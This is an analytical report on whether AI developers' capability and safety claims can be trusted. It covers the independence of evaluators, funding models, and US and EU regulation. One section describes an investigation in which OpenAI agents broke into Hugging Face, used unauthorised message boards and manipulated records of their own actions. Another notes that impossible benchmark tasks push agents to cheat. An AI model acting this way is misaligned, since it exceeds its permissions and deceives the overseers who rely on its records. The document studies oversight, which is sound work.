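These cases, like those of Devin and Llama 4, became well known because the claims were striking or the failures embarrassing. They help show how claims go wrong, but counting the failures in the table would not give a failure rate, just as counting plane crashes in the news would not show how often planes crash.

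Estimating how often developers' claims hold up requires a sample chosen without knowing the results. Epoch AI came closer to this by taking the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and comparing the published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with its own. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch's. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch's test.

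One of the eight published scores, for a Mistral model, came from an outside tester whom the company endorsed. The other seven averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, which could easily be chance. Epoch's test was too imprecise to detect inflation below about four to six points in a single score. With only eight developers, the true share of significantly inflated scores could be as high as 31% (the 95% upper bound). The study is good evidence that large exaggerations are uncommon on a simple, public test that anyone can rerun. The o3 and Sakana claims involved private problems or new software, where exaggeration is easier and checking takes more work.

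Other collections show much larger gaps. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists a difference of about 22 points between the developer's score for Qwen2.5-72B and a public leaderboard's score on the same knowledge test, and about 18.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Because it lists only disagreements, it cannot show how common they are. Reuel and colleagues' broader comparison of repeated measurements does not show which party was right.

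In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models with published weights. The reports contained 73 claims that a design or training method was new. The developers had compared otherwise similar models with and without the new feature for only 19 of these claims. They had rerun rival models under the same conditions as their own in just eight reports. Türkoğlu relied on AI models to read the reports and notes that an untested claim may still be true.

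Every such count also leaves out claims that outsiders could not test. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, evaluators could test it, although its safeguards complicated the results. They could not test a related model, Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

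## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluator?

Anyone can buy a released product and test it, but an outsider who wants to see a company's logs or unreleased models needs the company's permission. The company can attach conditions that can affect what the outsider finds and publishes, even if everyone involved is honest. Epoch AI, for example, needed OpenAI's consent before it could disclose who had paid for FrontierMath.

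### How conditions can bias a true report

A developer usually chooses its own evaluators. Suppose ten qualified firms differ in how strict they are, and the developer hires the most lenient. On average, that firm will be about 1.5 standard deviations more lenient than the typical one, just as the best of ten leaderboard scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Unlike a lucky score, the firm's leniency will probably recur in its next evaluation.

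Developers can also turn evaluators down. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same day, it promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic later let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

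An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be gentle. Suppose a yearly audit is worth $500,000, the auditor hopes to do five more, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing them all by 20 percentage points. The harsh report then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 × $500,000, or $500,000, which equals the fee for one audit. The auditor can avoid this loss without lying, for example by calling a weakness "moderate" where "serious" would be equally defensible.

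The scope of the work determines which questions go unanswered. An evaluator who may ask only how a model behaved cannot report that managers ignored warnings about it. Limited time also makes problems easier to miss. If one transcript in 200 shows a serious problem and an evaluator can read 50 a day, the chance of missing the problem is about 61% after two days (0.995¹⁰⁰) and 8% after ten (0.995⁵⁰⁰). An evaluator who missed it could truthfully report "We found no evidence of this problem" after either period.

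A developer can also choose which model the evaluator may query, and offer one that nobody was worried about. If the developer reviews the report before publication, it can remove accurate findings or ask for softer wording. It also decides whether to invite the evaluator back, which puts pressure on an evaluator who hopes to return, even if the developer never mentions it.

### The investigation at OpenAI

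The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how these conditions work in practice. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators describe the terms of the investigation in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

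| Condition | Terms |
|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free API credits |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from June 26 to July 13 |
| Time | Three researchers, six days on site over three visits |
| Main model | The investigators could not query it |
| Review | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
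| Future access | OpenAI's decision |

Six of the seven questions resembled those METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behaviour. It was a fair question, and the investigators found that the benchmark probably had. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat.

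But the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. A report that can discuss the benchmark's faults but not the company's safeguards may give readers a lopsided view of who was responsible, even if every sentence is correct.

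OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered. The company has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

The original plan allowed the investigators only two days on site. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them recalls learning on the second-to-last day that the agents had gone to great lengths to manipulate the records of their own actions. If OpenAI had kept to that plan, the report would probably have lacked this finding, one of its most important. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back twice and giving it more data each time.

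The extra data also let the investigators check whether OpenAI had left much out. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended up with about 1,300. They then drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on that board. This is a good test for missing transcripts, though OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

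One internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use this model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test what it would do in other circumstances.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given them free credits for the model, which affected their method. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

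### Redactions, objections and reasons for accepting

The investigators state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted redactions include details of how the main model was trained. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

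Such a statement is useful because readers don't have to wonder whether a deleted line would have reversed a finding. They still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, and the statement covers only conclusions about the seven questions.

Critics online objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could delete text, withdraw the free credits and leave the investigators out next time. One thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn. According to Common Dreams, two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

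The investigators concede part of this in a footnote. They say that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

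The evaluators accepted the terms because they think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and they call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. If they had refused, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

That seems a reasonable decision. The published report contains embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents joined the attack, so OpenAI did not use its right to redact to hide everything that made it look bad. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but OpenAI would be wrong to cite it as evidence that its precautions were adequate.

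### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, both leading American developers promised to give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals.

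According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the account was not true of all its evaluators. Established partners choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but Anthropic reviews and approves reports from new evaluators until those evaluators are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts.

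The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but both replies confirm that the companies keep some control. Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because new firms are in the weakest position to resist requests for changes. OpenAI's practice is easier to defend if evaluators really can disclose every important cut. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, which gives evaluators more freedom than OpenAI described.

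Trade secrets and safety findings can't always be separated. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, knowing how much computing went into a training run might help a competitor, and it might also explain a sudden jump in a dangerous ability.

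A developer can weaken an evaluator's report by removing the evidence for its conclusion, even if the conclusion itself stays the same. Anthropic's redactions did this to METR's October assessment.

### Evaluators inside the company

The dispute became more pressing because developers were starting to place evaluators inside their companies. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work, although the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. No standards for such work exist yet, so Faculty and Anthropic largely have to decide between themselves what a thorough evaluation involves.

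On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that six METR evaluators had moved into its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings. That is close to what Amodei had promised. The Reuters story may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic's position had reportedly begun to shift a week earlier.

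Embedding evaluators in a company solves some of the problems in the OpenAI investigation. Evaluators who work there for months can follow unexpected leads, and the company has a harder time steering them towards documents that suit it. But they also get to know the people whose work they judge, and may come to share their assumptions.

Some of the proposed security measures could make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. One idea under discussion was for company staff to watch embedded teams as they work. The company would then learn what the evaluators suspect before they have proved it, and employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague. Another idea was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

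OpenAI plans instead to let outside groups test models during training. Apollo Research argues for this kind of work in an essay summarised by MINT Research. Apollo expects signs that a model is deceiving its developers to appear partway through training and then disappear before the final version, the only one most outsiders test. It also argues that outsiders can work alongside a training run without delaying the release, so evaluators would not have to rush before a launch.

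Apollo intends to do such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. Its argument is still good for claims about a model's honesty, where the final version may reveal little. But outsiders would learn much less if the developer chose which saved versions and training data they could see. Apollo notes that developers have the least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider.

### Refusing developers' money

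Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field faces doubts about both its science and its independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand this work. The simplest response to doubts about independence is to refuse developers' money. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for assessments like the one at OpenAI. AVERI, which ran the secret-question test of Google's Gemini, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Its director, Miles Brundage, said it took no compensation for that test.

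Both organisations accept API credits. AVERI lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as its donors. This exception is sensible, because few nonprofits could afford $400,000 for a single investigation, and credits can't pay salaries. Still, an evaluator whose methods require huge amounts of free computing would struggle to work without the company that provides it.

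Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, allows more kinds of funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, if Transluce discloses it and no funder gets editorial control. In 2025, Transluce received no money from developers, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had not carried out any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

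A donor who works at an AI company may also own part of it, and would then lose money if an evaluator's report lowered the company's value. This influence is weaker than a contract's because donors can't direct the work, but an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on wealth from the industry.

Transluce designed its conflict-of-interest policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish one. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a company offering its evaluator a job at four times their current salary in the middle of the evaluation.

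Rules could close these gaps by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers or to wait before joining a company they have assessed. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 cannot address the influence of evaluators' wish for future access. Disclosing that conflict does little, because every evaluator who needs a company's permission has it.

### Separating payment from selection

Philanthropy may not be able to pay for audits of every major developer. Brundage has raised two alternatives, according to MINT Research. One is for companies to pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, which would then pay the evaluators. If five companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withdraw at most a fifth of the money. The fund's managers would need to be independent, though, or the companies could jointly favour evaluators who are easy on all of them.

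The other is a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Each company would pay for its own audit, but somebody else would assign the auditor. In the earlier example, a harsh report would no longer cost the auditor $500,000 in expected future work, because the client could not decide who got the next job. This rule needs less central funding than a pool, but it needs a body that companies can't overrule.

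Brundage is most confident that the field needs an explicit policy. Without one, he expects the field to drift towards weak standards and funding from the companies under review, and he cites financial auditing as a warning.

### Evidence from other auditors

Publicly traded companies generally hire and pay the accountants who audit their books. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so a damaged reputation can be a severe punishment, but that risk didn't prevent the failure. We can't tell from one scandal how often payment affects auditors' judgement, or whether it caused this failure.

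*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports more direct evidence of bias from an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. No money was at stake, which suggests that merely taking the client's side can affect how an honest professional judges an unclear case, and many judgements about AI risk are at least as unclear.

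The strongest field experiment tested pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

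Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

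The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeated measurements. The auditors in Gujarat were also reporting false numbers, which is a cruder problem than interpreting an honest test leniently. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument can check whether an AI system's risk is "low". The results therefore apply best to claims that a second evaluator can test, such as a success rate on a set of tasks.

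For those claims, an AI version could be fairly simple. A neutral body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one for each developer, pay a fixed fee and have another evaluator repeat a sample of the tests. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations could do the work, and even fewer would be available if companies insisted that no evaluator work on two of them at once. The rules would also have to guarantee enough time, access to the relevant models and a right to publish. Otherwise, a developer that could no longer pick a lenient evaluator could still hamper a strict one by giving it too little time or the wrong model.

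## Does checking need the force of law?

A neutral body can assign evaluators only if developers have to accept them. Governments could require this before a launch. They can also punish a company after it makes a false claim, as American agencies already do under laws much older than today's AI.

### What a regulator has to show

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has to show that the company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. It can also win by showing that the company lacked good evidence when it made the claim, even if nobody has measured the true figure.

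This second route suits AI because developers hold most of the evidence. The FTC can demand a company's test records, and if the company has none, that counts against it. Buyers often fail to count it against a company when it says nothing about its tests.

The FTC took this route in 2025 against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. The underlying model came from an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway, who had trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. Workado had not tested it on the marketing copy that customers typically submitted.

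Workado took its 98.3% from the students' published results for academic text, which was not what its customers needed to check. On other kinds of writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of AI-written texts. The FTC called this barely better than a coin toss for customers who wanted to know whether a detector would flag their AI-written copy. The model was much better at recognizing human writing, getting roughly 96% of those texts right (2 × 74.5 − 53.2) if half the texts were human-written and both figures come from the same test.

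Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The FTC says the final order forbids the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The proposed terms, in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), included no fine but required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. A similar rule for every AI developer would fill many of the gaps in launch posts.

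Investors have separate protection under securities law. In a typical civil fraud case, the Securities and Exchange Commission must show that someone made a false or misleading statement in connection with the sale of securities, and that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. It must also show that the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, although negligence is enough under some provisions. Criminal prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

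In April 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of fabricating claims about what its AI could do. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases. He told investors that it needed people only in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that its true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers overseas were completing the orders by hand.

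### The cases of 2026

The FTC still brings such cases. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but continues to pursue companies for false statements about those capabilities.

In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to detect what people intended to buy from conversations near phones and smart speakers. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that no such capability existed. The firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a markup.

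The FTC accused Air AI, a startup that sold its services to entrepreneurs, of misrepresenting how well its products worked and making false promises about earnings and refunds. Air AI settled in March. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but Air AI and its owners could not afford it and will pay $50,000, according to CFO Dive.

Small penalties do little to deter other companies. Suppose an exaggerated claim brings in $10 million and regulators catch one such claim in ten. Leaving aside damage to the company's reputation, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make honesty more profitable.

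Delay is also a problem. Workado's advertisements ran until June 2024, and the FTC finalized its complaint 14 months later. A leading developer may replace a model several times in that period, so a correction would arrive after most customers had stopped using the model in question.

Misleading claims from the largest developers would also be harder to prosecute. American courts usually treat vague boasts such as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" as sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes literally. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is precise, but the score is real. OpenAI compared it with 7.8% for an older model without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. To act against that comparison, the FTC would have to show that the omission was likely to mislead customers and that customers cared about the result.

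The FTC may soon know more about how the leading companies support their claims. In October 2026, it sent subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic as AI Safety Incidents Trigger Consumer Protection* (2026). The investigation concerns safety incidents, but the FTC also asked for marketing materials and internal documents. Its staff could use these to compare what a company told customers with what the company's own tests found.

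### Laws that require checks in advance

Europe, California and Illinois have each passed laws on the most advanced models. These laws focus on severe dangers, so they are more likely to cover a claim that a model cannot help build a weapon than a claim that it fixes 80% of bugs.

| Law | Who has duties | Start date | Outside check | Relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Dangerous capabilities and other severe risks |
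| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | None required | Catastrophic risk and how the company manages it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Audits from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | Compliance with safety duties |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks and send the European Commission a report before they release a model. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, and MINT Research notes that these evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. A company can skip independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second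 exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do the work.

The European Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, whether or not the company signed the code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any.

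SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. This could apply to a company that deliberately ran a weak test and then declared its model harmless. The penalty for large developers is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

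Of the three, only Illinois requires a yearly audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and from 2028 large developers will have to commission an independent audit and publish a summary, MINT Research reports. These are compliance audits, so an auditor could approve a company's safety procedures without examining its scores on coding or mathematics tests.

Federal law does not require AI developers to have their claims checked. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills would introduce audits for frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is one current proposal on frontier AI.

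### The secret American framework

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the US government asks but does not require developers to give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Under the executive order, agencies use a classified benchmark to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, then use the result to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says that the order also calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property safeguards for models under review.

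Officials finished the White House AI framework by August 1 and showed it to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out, and that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned of a loss of public trust.

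The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents in August and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on its behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the text of the order, although Mondaq suggests that developers may feel they have little choice but to take part. Outsiders would need to see the framework to settle the point.

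By mid-September, the government had handed over 132 pages of records. They revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release the most important documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before.

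Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access. The government's grounds for withholding them include national security and confidential business information.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do well or to fail. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that he sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is sensible, because publishing who must be told about a dangerous result, and how long testers have, would not help anyone pass the test.

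### Who the government's testers answer to

The main US testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), written by a senator in June, cited reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

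In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

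The Associated Press added in November that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the account carried by ABC News, relies on two unnamed former officials and also confirms that the centre has stopped publishing its research. CAISSI has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI gave three investigators free computing worth 4% of CAISSI's annual budget for a single incident.

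Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither group has shown that the new arrangement has changed a test result. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell if the arrangement does change results.

The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government, and it has published detailed results on GPT-6 Astra and disclosed an error in its own setup. A government body can therefore report its findings openly. The institute's weakness is that it depends on developers' cooperation, and Anthropic declined to submit a model in September.

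### Voluntary or compulsory access

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it can keep up with the technology. US officials completed their framework within two months of the executive order, while audits under Illinois's SB 315 start almost 18 months after its signing. By then, auditors may want kinds of access that nobody foresaw when the law passed.

Laws can also define the problem too narrowly. California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The public still learned a good deal about the incident because OpenAI invited investigators in. This is evidence for voluntary access, although OpenAI set the terms. It is weaker evidence against legislation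 in general, since California could widen its definition.

Voluntary agreements can protect trade secrets by limiting what evaluators see and publish, and laws can protect them too. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep companies' confidential information private, and a statute could punish leaks by evaluators more severely than a contract could.

The best argument for making checks compulsory is that it would prevent companies from withdrawing when the findings look bad. Suppose evaluators test ten models from different developers and find serious problems in three, and two of those three developers withdraw before publication. Even if every published report were accurate, readers would see problems in one model out of eight, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%.

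There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic's refusal in September does not show that it was avoiding a bad result, and it later let the same institute test another model.

A group of U.S. senators wants Congress to set the rules, arguing in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026) that rigorous and predictable evaluation "requires a statutory framework". They expect clear standards to help American companies as well as the government, because customers would know the rules. This reply to the speed argument has some force, since a secret framework that officials can revise at any time gives them flexibility but is hard for a small developer to plan around.

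However, a legal duty does not guarantee an honest check. Pollution audits in Gujarat were compulsory, but the plants chose and paid their auditors, who passed many plants that broke the limits. Illinois will have developers commission their own audits, which is uncomfortably similar.

Europe has the closest thing to a trial of compulsory access for AI, but it has barely begun. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models had applied for almost two months when Anthropic, which had signed the code, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Yet Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test the model, far less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone, so this case suggests only that the duty did not get outside testers much time before it could be enforced with fines.

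The Commission's power to impose fines was four months old in December 2026, too new to judge its effect. The most useful evidence would be a comparison, before and after August 2026, of how long outsiders had with each model, what access they got and what they could publish. Companies could supply most of it by reporting those three facts in every system card.
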